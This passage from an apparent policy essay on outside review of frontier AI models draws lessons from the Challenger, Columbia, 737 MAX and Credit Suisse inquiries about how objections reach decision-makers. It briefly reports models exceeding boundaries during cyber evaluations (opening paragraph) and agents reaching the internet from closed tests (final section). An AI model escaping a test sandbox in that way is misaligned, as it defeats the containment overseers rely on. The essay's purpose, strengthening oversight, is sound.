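Outside testing can also cause harm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that models had gone beyond their intended boundaries during cyber evaluations at two outside partners. Giving more evaluators a model with weakened safeguards creates more places where a test can go wrong, so developers should check an evaluator's security before sharing it.

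Companies may use outside approval as cover. Hassabis expects developers to value the prestige of having their models tested, and a company could easily advertise the testing without mentioning how little the testers saw. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, warns that a process limited to the companies would also give governments cover by making them appear to be doing something.

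The completed reviews are some evidence against the strongest version of this charge. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published serious criticism of DeepMind's safety case, and METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate though it agreed with the conclusion. A company could quote only the agreement, but anyone can read the rest. Transluce has gone further by promising to report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

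A government review is much easier to misuse when its findings are secret. If a company announces that its model has completed the thirty-day review, its customers cannot find out whether the testers objected.

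## What accident investigations in other industries found

After a disaster, an official inquiry can often find out who objected beforehand and what happened to the objection. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion had six days at OpenAI, while staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had 18 months and about 600,000 pages of records for *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee held 79 hearings for *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024). Two American inquiries into lost space shuttles had similar access.

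### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The presidential commission that investigated the accident traced how the launch had passed through four levels of review.

| Level | Who | Part in the review | What they knew by launch |
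|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters | Certified in writing that the boosters were ready | Its engineers opposed launching in the cold; its managers had overruled them |
| III | Lawrence Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz, project managers at NASA's Marshall centre | Checked the contractor's certificate | They had heard the objection and considered it resolved |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, shuttle programme manager | Checked all the parts of the shuttle together | Nothing about the objection |
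| I | Jesse Moore, head of space flight at NASA | Chaired the final review | Nothing about the objection |

NASA officially classed the O-rings as parts that had no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a flight came back with a damaged secondary seal, Mulloy imposed a restriction on later launches. He waived it six times in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the restriction or the waivers, and the readiness paperwork for Challenger, which was several inches thick, didn't mention the problem.

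On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C). They feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joint in time. On a conference call that evening, they recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not recommend launching over the contractor's objections. Thiokol therefore had something close to a right to block the launch.

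Thiokol dropped its objection to launching in about half an hour. During a break in the call, its senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended launching. When Reinartz asked if anyone on the call had further comments, nobody spoke.

Lund later testified that contractors normally had to show that their part was ready to fly, but that evening Thiokol's staff had found themselves trying to prove that the booster would fail. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, had photographs of soot that had leaked past the seals on the coldest previous flight, but he had no figures to go with them, and a warm flight had leaked too. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that no such proof could exist, because five of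 the six joints of this type held even on the day of the accident. Someone at Model M's company could make the same mistake by asking the tester to prove that the score of five was real, when the launch team should have to show that it wasn't.

Reinartz decided not to tell Aldrich about the objection. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy phoned Aldrich to discuss whether ships could recover the boosters in rough seas, but he didn't mention the O-rings either. He testified that the matter belonged at his level and had been resolved there. Managers had also interpreted an earlier call differently. Reinartz's deputy believed that Thiokol was recommending a delay, while Reinartz thought it was only raising questions. A written recommendation addressed to Aldrich would have made Thiokol's position clear.

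### Damage that came to seem normal

The commission criticised managers at Marshall for trying to solve serious problems internally. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation, which she called the normalisation of deviance. A group notices a departure from what the design predicts, studies it, judges it acceptable and then treats that judgement as the starting point for the next case.

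The booster's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings. When some came back eroded, engineers worked out how much damage a seal could survive and concluded that there was a safety margin. Each safe return seemed to confirm the analysis, so slightly worse damage did not seem like a new problem. In Vaughan's account, people could reach a disastrous decision this way while following the rules.

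The testimony gives Vaughan's theory considerable support. Boisjoly, who argued hardest against the launch, said that earlier tests had made him comfortable with flying in normal conditions. Aldrich found that the booster project didn't class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never sent him the anomaly reports that would have alerted him. But the theory explains the years of accepting erosion better than it explains the night before the launch, when the engineers recognised that the cold was new and their managers overruled them.

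NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on February 1, 2003. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and NASA had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers dropped the requests. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that investigators found a "broken safety culture" with similarities to Challenger, in which cost and schedule took priority over safety. NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s.

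### An authority outside the programme

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint and created a safety office that reported to the head of the agency, but the shuttle programme still set its own technical limits. The board that investigated Columbia recommended transferring this power to an independent technical authority. Under the board's recommendations, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, only this authority could grant waivers. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly.

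These powers correspond closely to the failures that preceded the Challenger accident. Under such an authority, Mulloy could not have waived his own restriction, and the booster project could not have decided that erosion wasn't an anomaly.

NASA adopted the idea in a weaker form. By 2005 it had made its chief engineer the technical authority. A new administrator, Michael Griffin, then divided the authority among engineering, safety and medical staff, many of them at NASA's regional centres. Their funding is separate from the programmes they check, and they can appeal a disagreement up to the administrator.

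In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still come off its fuel tank. Reviewers could still only advise on whether to fly, and NASA Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. They accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. Unlike in the 1986 Challenger launch, the person who made the decision knew about the objections and who had raised them, and he defended his decision in public.

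The shuttle's later record is too short to show whether the reforms worked. NASA flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew, but it would have had about a two-in-three chance of doing so even at its earlier loss rate of two shuttles in 113 flights. It had also flown 87 missions safely between the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

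An airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. Manufacturers such as Boeing have employees, called authorised representatives, who do part of the checking on the FAA's behalf. The FAA allows this because they know the aircraft and it would struggle to hire enough people with the same knowledge. But the manufacturer pays them, and the FAA depends on what they tell it.

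The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, many people had known something important about MCAS before the crashes.

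| When | Who knew | What they knew | Who apparently did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2012 | Boeing staff, eventually including four authorised representatives | A test pilot took over ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic" | The FAA |
| 2013 | Boeing staff and one representative | Boeing planned to describe MCAS as part of an older system, to avoid extra certification and training | The FAA |
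| March 2016 | The managers of the 737 MAX programme | They had just approved a more powerful MCAS | The FAA officials who agreed, hours later, to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| 2016 | One representative | Pilots might struggle if MCAS activated repeatedly, and bad sensor data might affect it | The FAA |
| October 28, 2018 | The crew of the Lion Air aircraft | Switching off power to the tail control stopped the dive | The crew who flew it the next day, because the captain left this out of the log |

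Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, so the FAA needed to know the simulator result. Yet no rule required Boeing to share it, and the committee acknowledges that not all of the representatives' omissions broke FAA rules or guidance. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations, in which case a compliance audit would have passed the aircraft.

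The representatives may have had reason to keep quiet. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. FAA offices also shared information about MCAS poorly, and FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

Staff for the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and their language about Boeing is often harsh. For some items in the table, they inferred that nobody told the FAA because they found no record of anyone doing so. The documents they quote are stronger evidence, especially the minutes of the 2013 meeting, which contain a warning that emphasising MCAS as new could have a "greater certification and training impact".

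Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA can still delegate work to manufacturers, but it must now approve each employee they choose to act on the agency's behalf. Supervisors who interfere with these employees face civil penalties. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilots. An expert panel set up under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and furloughs.

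### Credit Suisse and its supervisor

FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator that supervised Credit Suisse, had warnings about the bank. FINMA oversees individual banks, while the Swiss National Bank monitors the financial system as a whole and the finance ministry works on the rules. Between 2012 and 2022, Credit Suisse lost a total of 32.3 billion francs and paid its staff 31.7 billion in variable compensation, which includes bonuses. Customers withdrew huge sums, and in March 2023 the authorities arranged an emergency takeover of Credit Suisse by its rival UBS.

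Before Credit Suisse collapsed, the Swiss regulator FINMA had sent the bank a letter every year describing what it needed to fix. FINMA doubted the bank's strategy and pay policy and found gaps in its risk controls. According to FINMA's own report, cited in Global Relay's *Swiss regulator calls for more powers after Credit Suisse collapse*, the regulator carried out 108 on-site reviews between 2018 and 2022 and identified 382 points requiring action.

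The Swiss Parliamentary Investigation Committee concluded that FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, had used its supervisory tools extensively but that Credit Suisse had made little progress. FINMA had to repeat some requests for years and very rarely turned them into formal rulings, which would have been easier to enforce. The committee also found that FINMA had conducted eight proceedings against Credit Suisse staff without banning anyone, according to Swissinfo.

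In 2017 FINMA eased the rules for the parent bank by granting it a "regulatory filter", which cancelled the effect of an upcoming accounting change on the capital it reported to regulators. Capital is a bank's buffer against losses. FINMA expected the filter to be worth about 8 billion francs, but it was worth 15.3 billion when the bank first used it in 2019. Without it, the parent's capital ratio would have fallen to 5% by the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum, and FINMA would have had grounds to demand more capital sooner. The inquiry judged the filter lawful but inappropriate. The Swiss National Bank had expressed reservations about it at the time.

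A good score on one measure may also have been falsely reassuring. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reports that only months before its rescue, the bank had earned full marks for resolution planning, the preparations for winding it up in a crisis. Those marks didn't measure how close the bank was to failing.

FINMA says it intervened early and met resistance. A senior FINMA official said that preventing a bank's collapse isn't the supervisor's job, according to The Swiss Times' *Finma harshly criticizes former CS management* (2023). Swissinfo reports that FINMA also says it went to the limits of its legal powers and has asked for the power to impose fines. The inquiry blamed the bank's managers for the crisis and did not find that misconduct by the authorities had caused it, but still recommended giving FINMA more powers. FINMA (2024)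 welcomed that recommendation and said it understood the criticism of how it had implemented the filter.

Fines would probably help even a regulator that rarely issued formal rulings, because they would give it an option short of drastic action. A supervisor may hesitate to take drastic action against a weak bank because the news could frighten customers into withdrawing their money. An AI reviewer whose only power is to cancel a launch might hesitate for a similar reason. The power to order a ten-hour rerun would be easier to use.

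### How well the comparison holds

Some of these remedies assume that people know how the technology should behave. NASA's engineers knew that hot gas shouldn't erode an O-ring, so an independent authority could have called the erosion an anomaly. AI developers have no comparable description of how a model should work internally, but they do have firm expectations about how it should interact with its surroundings. For example, an agent in a closed test should not reach the internet. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents break that expectation, and the tests continued. This looked like an early stage of the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described, although the shuttle engineers had years to get used to the damage. A body outside the research team could keep a list of such expectations and decide when a model has violated one.

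Thiokol's advice to stay within previous experience also relied on a fairly stable design. Every new frontier model goes beyond previous experience in some respect, so a strict version of this rule would prohibit every release. A company could still refuse to let customers run a model unattended for longer than the company has tested it.

A duty to disclose test results helps more when the failure mode is known and measurable. Boeing could put a number on the danger because a pilot response slower than ten seconds might be catastrophic, and a simulator could measure response times. Tests of an AI model's hacking ability can come close to this kind of measurement. Nobody has an equivalent number for misalignment, so disclosure would help less there.

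The findings about delegation and formal rulings depend on a regulator with legal powers. No US agency has to certify an AI model before its release, so Congress could not simply extend the 2020 law's system for approving individual employees to AI companies. But people at those companies already write reports for regulators in California and the EU while their employers decide their pay. Lawmakers would not need to create a licensing system before penalising managers who interfere with those reports.

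The findings about how information reaches people with authority don't depend on any of this. Aldrich, the FAA officials who approved the manual and the second Lion Air crew all lacked a fact that somebody nearby had. OpenAI's incident leaders were in the same position before the Hugging Face intrusion. In the Credit Suisse case, however, the warnings did reach a body with power. A reviewer's request therefore needs a deadline and a consequence that everyone knows beforehand, or the reviewer may have to repeat it every year.

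Because these inquiries started from failures, they can't show how many warnings should have gone higher. Mulloy testified that his level dealt with many problems that never reached Aldrich or Moore. If managers had reported all of them, the O-rings might have been one item on a very long list. A narrower rule would require managers to report any case in which they had overruled their own specialists. Aldrich would have learned about the O-rings under that rule, but it would not have covered Model M's score, because nobody had overruled the tester. The rule would also have to cover safety results still unresolved when the decision is due.
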